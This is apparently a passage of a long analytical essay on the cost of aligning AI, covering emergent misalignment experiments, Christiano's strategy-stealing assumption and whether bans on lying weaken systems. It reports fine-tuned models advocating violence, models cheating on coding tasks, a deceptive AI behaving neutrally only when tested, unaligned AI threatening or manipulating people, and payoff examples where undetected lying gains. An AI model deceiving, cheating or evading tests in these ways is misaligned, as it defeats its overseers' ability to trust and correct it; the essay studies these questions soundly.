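Both averages are two thirds of the first robot's, so the second robot also takes the detour. The two robots would make the same choice whatever the options were worth, because the change in the second robot's values always cancels the change in its beliefs. Someone watching both robots couldn't tell which one cares more about busy corridors. A developer who trains a system only on its behaviour has the same problem and may need other evidence, such as the system's stated predictions or its internal workings. Gathering that evidence adds to the pointing cost.

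Some systems may have no separate values to find. Taylor suggests that the parts of a human brain that seem to hold values may be more like a deep Q-learning function, which estimates how good each action is. That estimate already combines what is likely to happen with how much it matters. People also change their values by thinking and talking about them, so "human values" are not fixed.

Taylor tells a commenter that aligning a superintelligence with the values humans have now is probably impossible. If that is right, no amount of spending would produce a superintelligence aligned in this sense. But Taylor describes these arguments as intuitive and not mathematically rigorous. Another commenter replies that an agent of any intelligence could still reach any coherent goal stated in terms that closely match reality, and guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is 60 degrees,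 not Taylor's 3, though nobody has measured either angle. A rival that wanted its system to keep some other human-scale goal, such as profit, would face the same difficulty, so the aligned system wouldn't necessarily fall behind.

### Are humane goals harder to build in?

Even if developers can choose a system's goal, some goals may be harder to build in than others. Bostrom claims that humane goals are harder than simple ones. A short program can define the digits of pi, but nobody knows how to define human welfare so precisely.

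The hospital robot shows why such a definition would be long. The hospital cares about speed, people's convenience, noise at night, patients' privacy and keeping the way clear for stretchers, and its priorities change in an emergency. If the developer leaves one of these out of the reward function, the planner gives it no weight and will sacrifice it to save a few seconds. Armstrong describes this kind of failure, in which programmers give an AI exactly the goal they wrote down and only later realise it wasn't the one they wanted.

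Humane goals would then be harder to give a model than simple ones, because they take more work to specify and check. One reply is that language models learn human concepts anyway. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this might work. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters. Later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. If this is right, a developer doesn't have to define kindness, because the model has already learned what kind people do in order to predict what they write, and an unaligned competitor's model will have learned it too.

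To use invented numbers in Taylor's code-length formula, a humane goal might take a million bits to specify from scratch but only a few hundred in a model that already represents it, because the developer only has to pick it out. Bostrom's ordering might even be reversed, since it could be harder to turn a language model into a pure sand-counter than into a decent assistant when very few characters in human writing care only about counting sand. A commenter under Millidge's post similarly suggests that models of this kind are good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have.

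But understanding a value is different from having it. Human writing also includes the words of con artists and tyrants, and a model that can predict what they write has learned about their goals too. So language models may save developers the work of describing good values, but developers still have to get a model to act on those values and check that it keeps doing so. Experiments since 2025 give some idea of how easily this can go wrong.

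### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour on many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training, on code with security flaws. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.) The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

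Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the training set contained 6,000 examples. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6 per cent figure is therefore the better guide to how far the effect spreads.

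In the control experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both models had learned to write similar code, yet they behaved very differently elsewhere, which suggests that the coding skill did not determine the model's values. However, the developers could not change the model's conduct in one area without affecting its conduct in others. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a model's values are linked to one another than that they are linked to its capability.

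The control may not work for every model. When Nadaf trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on both datasets, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational version, so the difference had disappeared or even reversed. These experiments also score what models write, and a model that writes praise for dictators doesn't necessarily have a new final goal.

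Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models showed it in one of two training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

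Some apparent misalignment could also be a loss of ability, since a model that gives dangerous medical advice may have become worse at medicine. Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark to distinguish the two. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, while measuring capability and coherence separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no broad misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in quite different ways, so a single score is a poor check on whether a model has the intended goals. However, they trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

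### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers also disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Nadaf compared the model's internal activity when told that a speaker was reckless with its activity when told that the same speaker was careful. The differences lay along a small set of directions, which were largely the same across four unrelated subjects and were present before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

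The treatment also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so Nadaf had not separated that behaviour from its side effect. Losing it mattered little here because it was harmful, but a company teaching a model something useful might not be able to accept that loss. Nadaf also reports that the methods that worked had to act during training and measurably reduced capability, and that attempts to edit the finished model's weights failed. This fits Millidge's argument that changing a system's goals late is expensive, although the evidence comes from one model of modest size.

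In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness" across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07. Another AI model scored the answers for evilness, and its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones.

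The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also compared a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on insecure code, and found that the internal directions associated with misalignment in the two models had almost nothing in common.

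The dispute affects the cost of safety. If misalignment always depends on one shared structure, as Nadaf's results suggest, a single safeguard might work across many subjects. If misalignment varies with the dataset, as Li and colleagues argue, developers may need to check each new dataset, but they could predict which prompts were most at risk and test those first.

### What it costs to prevent

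The most optimistic figures come from Schreiber and Goldstein, who saved copies of their models at regular intervals during training. On average, the last copy without broad misalignment had learned 93 per cent of the task. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early preserved at least 90 per cent of the task, and in the other two, 75 and 87 per cent. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it more gently removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task.

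These numbers measure the penalty, 7 per cent or less, for avoiding one side effect of a bad dataset, not the alignment tax for a whole system. The task was writing insecure code, which few customers want. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) notes that other researchers have also called training on narrow data an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that they recommend mixing in harmless data.

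Early stopping may also work less well when the training material resembles the questions people will ask. Schreiber and Goldstein found that after medical training, early stopping avoided the unwanted effect in only 67 per cent of cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and varied how quickly it learned at different stages. None of the schedules produced a model that behaved clearly better and had learned the advice equally well. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model becomes misaligned in general more easily than it becomes misaligned only on the narrow task.

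If bad behaviour spreads so easily, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two models with the same amount of computing, one on ordinary training data alone and the other with 5 per cent of that data replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three.

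In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health for the 5 per cent. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of these, which used coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is the best evidence here that setting a model's goals can take little work, because the developer didn't have to teach good conduct separately in every field. However, many of the evaluations were OpenAI's own, and a score of 0.400 means the model still cheated often.

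The intervention used the same amount of computing, but the researchers took out ordinary data, so the model missed whatever it would have learned from that data. Evaluations of honesty or health advice can't measure that loss.

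## Can an aligned system copy an unaligned rival's strategy?

A system with exactly the goals its developer intended may still have to compete with one that has very different goals. One reason for optimism is that the aligned system could do whatever its rival does. If an AI whose goal is to make paperclips earns a fortune by trading shares, an AI that works for people can trade in the same way. Their goals would then affect how they spend their money, but not how quickly they make it.

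Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) develops this argument. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. He hopes that, on average, at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then go to things humans like, but this depends on whether humans can keep up with the AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible" influence.

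Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it. Money and computers are flexible, but a warehouse full of paperclips isn't. Humans need flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a paperclip maximiser's goal is already set. The assumption is therefore that humans can postpone deciding how to use their influence without falling behind.

### Where orthogonality and instrumental convergence come in

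Instrumental convergence supports optimism here, although it usually appears in arguments for pessimism because it suggests that even an AI that only wanted to count grains of sand would want to take people's resources. If resources help with almost any goal, then a good plan for gathering them is as useful to an aligned system as to a paperclip maximiser. Copying would be pointless if the two systems needed completely different things from the start.

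The argument also needs the orthogonality thesis, because an aligned system can't match its rival's plans unless it can be equally intelligent. One of Christiano's examples of failure is a world where smart AIs inevitably want to fill the universe with paperclips. Building a very smart AI would then be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips, and nobody else could copy it.

We can't use the strategy-stealing assumption to show that the pointing cost is low, because a high pointing cost would make the assumption false. The assumption is more informative about the content cost. If the pointing cost is low and the assumption holds, a humane goal is not much of a handicap in gathering resources.

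Some strategies are easier to copy than others. Christiano thinks an aligned AI can copy most ways of gathering resources exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Working mainly with people who share one's values is harder to copy because it depends on how many such people there are, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the other way round. Some political manoeuvres may be impossible to copy. If one side exploits an obscure parliamentary rule that happens to favour its values, the other side might have to replace the parliament instead.

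Christiano focuses on each side's share of the resources rather than the total because he thinks that, apart from causing extinction, our decisions mostly affect how much each party's preferences count. Settling space sooner would make more resources available, but he expects human decisions to change the date by only decades, which is very little compared with the millions of millennia that astronomical events take.

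### Taylor's symmetry argument

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* provides the mathematical basis for the 99 per cent figure. In these games, every player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed reward among the players, with no one receiving a negative share. The games are symmetric, so a player's reward depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. Rewards may also depend on an unknown fact about the world.

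Taylor proves that a coalition that knows the other players' policies and contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the reward, where k is any whole number greater than 1. For example, if k is 100, such a coalition with 99 per cent of the players can expect at least 99 per cent of the reward.

To prove this, suppose there are 100 players, and one of them is an unaligned AI that mines iron with a probability of 70 per cent and builds ships otherwise. The other 99 are allies, and each makes its own random choice with the same probabilities. All 100 players have the same policy in a symmetric game, so each can expect one hundredth of the reward, and the allies can expect 99 hundredths between them. The allies don't need to know whether iron or ships will be more valuable, because the answer affects all the players equally.

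The allies also don't need to coordinate better than their opponent. This matters because a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. If the minority had several members, the majority would divide into groups of the same size, and members would only need to share secrets within their own group.

However, Taylor points out that real strategies depend on an agent's circumstances. If an AI gets rich by digging at a site it owns, its rivals can't dig there too. They would have to copy its general method for turning circumstances into resources, and Taylor doesn't know how to extract such a method from another agent's policy. Christiano partly answers this in the discussion under his post, where he explains that he has in mind an aligned AI whose judgements about resources reflect everything unaligned AIs know about which ones will be useful. Such an AI could work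 out good plans for its own circumstances without deciphering its rival's plans.

The theorem also guarantees less when the numbers don't divide evenly. A commenter under Taylor's post notes that a majority can lose a symmetric game in which one side's gains are the other's losses. For example, suppose five players each stake a dollar and choose red or blue, and those who pick the more popular colour lose their dollars to those who pick the less popular one. Two players form an alliance and choose different colours. The other three do best if they also split, but they still get only $2.50 of the $5. They are 60 per cent of the players but get half the money, which is all that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

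Minorities have no comparable guarantee. Taylor describes a game that divides the reward among players who choose the most popular action. With 1,000 possible actions, a majority can secretly agree on one chosen at random, and each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. On average, the majority gets at least 99.9 per cent of the reward. So the argument is encouraging if most powerful AI systems are aligned, as Taylor says, but it gives little reassurance to a single careful developer whose competitors are mostly careless.

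### Failures of alignment

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He gives little thought to one of them, the possibility that influencing simulations of civilisations like ours is an important part of what we do, because he sees no obvious way for this to break the assumption. He considers a failure of AI alignment the most important. If people can build smart AIs but not aligned ones, they can't necessarily use AI to gain flexible influence.

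In that case, humans might control 99 per cent of the world's resources only on paper. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano imagines a world with 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AI systems, which do nearly all the important intellectual work. If these systems aren't trying to do what people want, he expects the outcome to be what the systems want. He compares humanity to a rich person with very little influence, whose instructions to subordinates never come to anything and who has no way to find out who is responsible.

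People can also lose influence to their descendants. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to make later generations share them. Christiano calls this the most obvious and important way that strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he worries about it roughly a tenth as much as other kinds of value drift. One reason is that he sympathises with future generations, since he could easily have been born into one. Another is that he sees a good chance of machines making most decisions within 60 years, when people could choose whether to hand over power to the next generation. He would worry more if, for example, genetic engineering substantially changed what people want.

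Institutions raise a similar problem. If large organisations work much better when they pursue simple measures of success, society might end up serving those measures. Christiano considers this problem real but smaller than AI alignment, because he thinks institutions are still weaker than people in the relevant sense. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to earn wages and dividends for people.

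### People as a weak point

An aligned AI has to keep people alive, both because they want to live and because they may need time to work out what else they want. A paperclip maximiser has no such responsibility, so it could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or destroy ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano notes that the asymmetry could go the other way, because machines depend on complex infrastructure that might be even more vulnerable. As an extreme measure, people could go into storage until it was safe to revive them. He thinks this would work but that most people would hate it, and it almost certainly won't be necessary.

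Manipulation could be harder to guard against than physical attack. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, an opponent can redirect the AI by changing Paul's mind, without having to kill him. Paul could protect himself by speaking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but people would probably find this much harder to accept than avoiding physical dangers. Christiano therefore suggests that vulnerability to persuasion might be worse than physical vulnerability, and says it could become a huge liability.

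A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might also win people over more easily than a subtle set of values. Its supporters could then gain followers by persuasion in a way that others couldn't copy. Christiano thinks this matters more than people's fragility, because it could happen before powerful AI exists.

These weaknesses are content costs, because they come from a goal that depends on living people and what they want. Defences could reduce them, but the defences would have drawbacks too.

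### Threats and recklessness

In Taylor's games the total reward is fixed, so nobody can threaten to destroy it, as they could in the real world. Christiano imagines that 99 per cent of agents have one set of values and 1 per cent have another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority would have no way to copy this. If the threat worked, a minority with 1 per cent of the resources would get 50 times its original share. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

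Even without threatening anyone, an agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies that a more cautious agent would avoid. Christiano thinks this matters less, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Few people want to kill everyone, but he doesn't think they are rare enough for accidents to be the greater danger. He adds that this depends on the technology available and that he could easily be wrong.

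If attacking is much easier than defending, access to the same strategies may not protect the majority. For example, a group that can copy a cyberattack still has to repair its own power grid after an attack. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends several layers of defence, but concludes that the balance between attackers and defenders remains uncertain. A world with many AI agents could therefore face an existential threat even if researchers had solved technical alignment.

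### Coordination

Unaligned AIs might also cooperate more easily than people do. If one AI aims to make paperclips and another aims to make staples, they can agree on a formula that gives weight to both and build a single system to pursue it. People who don't yet know what they want can't write such a formula, so they have to agree on how to govern whatever they produce together, which may take longer and work less well. A single coalition of AIs could then be highly efficient, while humans failed to form 99 equally efficient ones.

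Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because people have reasonable ways to share flexible influence. They can divide the proceeds of a joint project, let members vote to block certain uses, or hold a lottery. If 99 equal groups pool their resources and choose one group at random to control the pool, each group's expected influence stays the same, but the pool has a single owner. Many of these arrangements work much better among people who trust one another or want similar things. A group would be unlikely to enter the lottery if it expected the winner to do something terrible.

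### Spending and saving

People also care about things other than their influence over the distant future, such as food, homes and holidays, and an aligned AI would help to provide them. An unaligned AI with a long-term goal could instead invest almost everything it had.

In Christiano's example, the AI invests all of its 1 per cent and humans invest only a tenth of their 99 per cent. The AI therefore invests 1 unit and the humans invest 9.9. If influence depends on investment, the AI's share is

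1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 0.092

or about 9 per cent, which Christiano rounds to 10. The table shows how the result depends on how much people invest.

| Fraction of their resources that humans invest | Units humans invest | Units the AI invests | AI's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Half | 49.5 | 1 | 2% |
| A tenth | 9.9 | 1 | 9% |
| A hundredth | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |

Christiano calls this a "one-time advantage". He suggests considering only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term, as if one group of humans spent 90 per cent of human-owned wealth on the present and another invested the rest. The spenders stop competing at the start, but the investors can then copy the AI's strategy. If the AI starts with 1 unit and the investors with 9.9, and both double their investments every decade, they will have 2 and 19.8 units after ten years, so the AI's share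 will still be about 9 per cent.

This works only if people leave their investments alone. Suppose they spend half of their fund at the end of every decade. The fund doubles each decade and then falls back to 9.9 units, while the AI's investment grows to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units. After 40 years, the AI has about 62 per cent of the total. The AI's advantage would then recur every decade, and a small unaligned minority could eventually overtake everyone else.

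The majority could respond by taxing savers, as Christiano suggests. If people took half of the AI's original unit and invested it themselves, the AI would have 0.5 units out of 10.9, or just under 5 per cent. This requires people to have enough power to collect the tax, and it does not involve copying the AI's strategy.

Wei Dai finds Christiano's treatment of savings "too glib" because people might conclude, after enough reflection, that they should have cared far more about the long term. Even a one-time loss could then deprive them of much of what the universe has to offer, and Wei Dai isn't sure that the loss would happen only once. Christiano replies that he does worry that people won't understand or care about the long-term future, and particularly that they might hand over their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He concedes that this failure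 probably belongs on his list.

People may also care about how they acquire resources. A system with no scruples might get ahead of one that refuses to cheat, and Christiano accepts that strong preferences of this kind would probably violate the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority could agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. An AI that wants little except to spread, which Carlsmith describes as having locust-like values, would have no scruples and no reason to use resources for comfort. Christiano expects most short-term human preferences to be compatible with self-defence and gathering resources, so he doesn't think these complications will make a big difference, though he isn't confident.

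### One AI that serves many goals

Christiano's assumption is about competition between agents. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, applies the idea to a single AI. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), he imagines giving copies of one AI to people with different values. If the AI serves them all equally well, giving it to everyone should not change anyone's share of the world's resources. Hubinger expects most early advanced AIs to be similar, because copying a design is easier than inventing a new one. If he is right, a bias in one design could affect almost everyone who uses AI.

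Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, proposes a way to measure such a bias. First, he ranks the possible actions by how well they serve a goal. He then finds the fraction q for which a random choice from the top q of the actions would do at least as well as the AI. The AI's optimisation power for that goal, in bits, is

−log₂ q

Suppose an AI is as good at raising revenue as a random choice from the top 1/1,024 of actions, so its power for this goal is 10 bits. When it tries to improve its users' lives, it only matches a random choice from the top eighth, so its power for that goal is 3 bits. Hubinger calls an AI or a training procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if these numbers have a low standard deviation across all the goals people might want to give it. For the two goals above, the standard deviation is 3.5 bits. An AI with 6 bits for both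 goals would have a standard deviation of zero, even though it was worse at raising revenue.

Hubinger's measure compares an AI's actions with the other actions available for the same goal, so it doesn't penalise the AI just because a goal is difficult. It resembles strong orthogonality in this respect, although it could in principle give different results for different training methods.

Hubinger says current training procedures produce systems that are much better at goals that are easy to measure. A developer can train a system to increase sales by rewarding it whenever sales rise. There is no comparable measure of whether the world is in a good state, so the developer has to rely on a rough substitute or on people's judgement, which gives the system a less reliable signal to learn from.

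His example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Suppose Google builds an AI that really tries to do whatever Pichai tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be a good place. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other values, he might give it a lot of power to do that without realising that those values will lose out. Or he might see the danger but feel forced to go ahead because competitors are using similar systems.

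This can happen without an unaligned rival. Even if every company's systems faithfully followed instructions and the alignment tax were zero, competition would still direct resources towards whatever the systems did best. This would hurt people's harder-to-measure goals without necessarily hurting any company that had invested in alignment.

One solution would be to build an AI like the hospital robot, with a neutral planner and a separate goal. Hubinger argues that this design could also make oversight easier. Some strategies a system needs to compete may be hard to justify to a human overseer, but if the system could show that a strategy was neutral between goals, it could skip the usual evaluation.

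A commenter under the 2019 post doubts that planning and goals will separate cleanly, and the experiments on emergent misalignment lend some support to that doubt. Another warns that a deceptive AI might behave neutrally only when it detects a test. Hubinger replies that the test would examine the AI's internal algorithm as well as its outputs, but he admits that an AI able to plan beyond the immediate task could still cheat. He presents his formula as a starting point for research, and the post reports no trials on real systems.

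### A premise or a research aim?

Part of the disagreement about strategy-stealing comes from the name "strategy-stealing assumption". Wei Dai points out that "assumption" suggests Christiano takes the claim to be true and draws conclusions from it, but people also use the phrase for the research aim of making the claim true. That aim is worthwhile only if it is feasible and achieving it would give people most of what they really want. If not, Wei Dai suggests, it might be better to seek a decisive lead over unaligned AI or to persuade governments to coordinate.

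Christiano replies that he did mean a premise, which someone could use to argue that a particular AI would lead to an acceptable outcome. He would welcome a different name for the research aim. A premise that researchers are still trying to make true is not evidence that aligned systems can already compete on equal terms. Wei Dai also sees a tension between long-term competitiveness and corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it.

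Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true", but is a good enough approximation that people can basically act as if it were and then consider each potential failure separately. He finds this encouraging because it lowers the standard for alignment. Researchers could aim for an AI that gathers flexible influence as well as its rivals do and lets people decide how to use it, even if the AI doesn't yet know what humanity ultimately wants.

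His own list gives some reason to be less confident. Most of the failures favour agents with simple goals, few scruples and little to protect, so they are more likely to add up than to cancel out. But he gives no probabilities, and several of the failures would matter only if a small minority could make a credible threat or keep growing for a long time without interference.

Christiano thinks a large coalition of humans would have better options than copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. If an AI threatened to release a plague, people could shut down its computers instead of making a plague of their own, provided they found out in time, agreed to act and still controlled the power supply.

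## Do limits on what a system may do make it weaker?

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, whereas many safety measures limit the means a system may use. For example, two negotiating systems could have the same goal of winning contracts, but only one might be forbidden to lie.

A developer could also write the ban into the goal by giving a very low score to any plan in which the system lies. The two approaches would usually lead to the same choices. But a ban on lying differs from a goal of reducing the number of lies in the world. A system with that goal might tell one lie to prevent ten others, which the ban would forbid. Developers who forbid deception usually mean the ban, so the system has to give up some plans that would serve its goal.

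### The smaller set of plans

A short argument suggests that every such limit is a handicap. Let A be the set of plans a system could carry out, B the plans that remain once a rule has removed some of them, and U(p) the value of a plan p for the system's goal. Every plan in B is also in A, so

max U(p) for p in B ≤ max U(p) for p in A

The best permitted plan can't be better than the best plan overall, because an unrestricted system could choose the permitted plan too. The loss from the rule is the difference in value between these two plans.

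This proves only that the loss is zero or more. There is a loss only if the rule removes the best plan and leaves none equally good. A hospital robot whose only goal is speed takes two minutes longer if it may not use the main corridor, its fastest route. A ban on the outdoor path doesn't slow it down, because it would never have gone that way.

Suppose a negotiating system can choose between a deceptive plan worth 10 to the company and an honest plan, the best available, worth 9. If nobody ever detects the deception, the ban on lying leaves the company worse off by 1.

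Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the customer detects the lie, and that this would cost the company 5. The deceptive plan is then worth

10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5

The honest plan is still worth 9, so an unrestricted system would also choose honesty, and the ban changes nothing. With these payoffs, the ban lowers the expected payoff only if the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. It could also raise the payoff if the system misjudges the risk. If the system estimated the chance at only 10 per cent, it would value the deceptive plan at 9.5 and choose it, and the company would average half a point less than if it had forbidden lying.

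Finally, suppose other firms offer a deal worth 2, but only to systems they can verify are honest. The restricted system now gets 9 + 2 = 11. The unrestricted system can't get the deal just by telling the truth this time, because the firms want assurance that it won't lie at other times.

| Situation | Best result without the ban | Best result with the ban | Cost of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects deception | 10 | 9 | 1 |
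| 30 per cent chance of detection, with a loss of 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Nobody detects deception, but verifiably honest systems get an extra deal | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Both detection and the extra deal | 9 | 11 | −2 |

The negative costs don't contradict the inequality, which assumes that a plan is worth the same whether or not the system has other plans available. That assumption doesn't hold here, because other firms treat a system that can't lie differently, which makes the honest plan worth more to it. Bostrom makes a similar point about knowledge in a footnote. In standard models, extra information never has negative value because an agent can ignore it, but he notes that these models assume, among other things, that agents are not transparent to one another.

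If the unrestricted system can give up lying at any time and prove that it has done so, it can also get 11, because adopting the ban is one of its available plans. The ban then makes a system neither weaker nor stronger than the unrestricted one. A developer who imposes the ban gains an advantage only if rivals can't or won't offer the same proof.

The inequality also assumes that both systems find their best plans. A hospital robot that faces ten turns with four options each has about a million possible routes. If a rule removes one option at every turn, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes remain, about one eighteenth as many. With limited time to search, the restricted robot might find a better route than the unrestricted one. That would be luck unless the rule tended to remove bad options, as a rule against entering dead ends would.

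### Commitment as an advantage

In Bostrom's example of a useful limit, an agent adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will make deals with it. He adds that if agents could change their goals flexibly and let others see the changes, they could enforce deals among themselves, even without a court.

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar idea. The theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. For example, two firms' AI systems might promise to tell each other about security flaws they find. Each gains 3 points if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that system gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, a system gains one point more by breaking the promise, so two systems that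 maximise their own gains will both break it and get 1 each.

Gauthier's alternative is constrained maximisation. As Darwall (2022) explains it, an agent that can make a mutually beneficial agreement in a prisoner's dilemma should keep it, and in every other situation should maximise its own utility. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that Gauthier's conclusion applies under certain conditions and to fair schemes of cooperation. The agent accepts the constraint entirely out of self-interest. According to MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that being disposed to behave morally towards others who share that disposition brings an agent the highest utility it can practically get from dealing with them.

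An obvious reply is that seeming trustworthy and then cheating would be even better. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports Gauthier's answer that people are too "translucent" to do this reliably. Others can't read their minds completely, but they sometimes notice bad intentions and then refuse to deal.

How translucent an agent needs to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose that a partner who suspects cheating makes no deal, which leaves each side with 1, and that a partner who does make a deal always keeps it. If the partner sees through a would-be cheat with probability d, the cheat can expect

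4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

An honest system that every partner recognises as honest gets 3, so it does better than the cheat if d is more than one third. But partners may wrongly suspect an honest system, and if they recognise its honesty with probability h, it expects 1 + 2h. When partners catch half of all cheats, a cheat expects 2.5, so an honest system does better only if partners recognise it more than 75 per cent of the time. An honest developer therefore needs a test that honest systems pass and dishonest systems fail.

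Software might be easier to check than people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes work by Peter Danielson, who treats agents as computer programs that can read and run one another. He wrote an approximation to constrained maximisation that cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate, but defects against programs that always defect. It can't handle every program, because two programs that each wait for the other's choice may loop for ever. A trained AI model is also much harder to read than a short program, and nobody can yet inspect its weights and be certain that it will keep a promise.

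A good reputation could sometimes serve the same purpose as a limit. A system that expects to meet the same customers again has a reason to treat them honestly, even if it would lie to a stranger. That reason disappears in the last deal, because there is no longer a reputation to protect. If two maximisers know they will make exactly ten deals, each expects the other to cheat on the tenth, so neither has a reason to be honest on the ninth, and so on back to the first. They get 10 points each, while two reliable promise-keepers would get 30. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people usually cooperate until the last few rounds of such games, which suggests that the reasoning depends on unrealistic assumptions about what the players know. A verified limit may therefore add most value in one-off deals, final deals and deals where cheating is hard to detect.

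### The main objection to Gauthier

Parfit objects that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, because that is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It was rational for the second to become someone who ignores threats, but it would be irrational to ignore this one, because he would die to save a coconut.

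Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later held that agents needn't keep a disposition once they know that acquiring it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might have saved the islander's life on an earlier occasion. Acquiring it would then have been good for him overall, and Gauthier's revised view would still imply that he should act on it and die. Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be useful at the time of acting. But then he could no longer show that it is rational to keep a promise that one could break secretly and quickly, because it would be better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

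This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wants to show that acting morally is always rational. It is less of a problem for a developer who wants customers, because customers care whether a system will keep its promises and don't need to know whether a philosopher would call this rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the related point that transparent agents may be better off if they can adopt irrevocable "action protocols" instead of following whatever intentions they have when they act.

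Parfit's argument creates a practical difficulty if a system can change itself. A system that is honest only because honesty benefits it would have a reason to drop its honesty just before a betrayal that would benefit it more. Bostrom's agent is safer because keeping promises is one of its final goals. Breaking a promise would go against that goal even if nobody found out, so the agent would have a reason to keep the goal.

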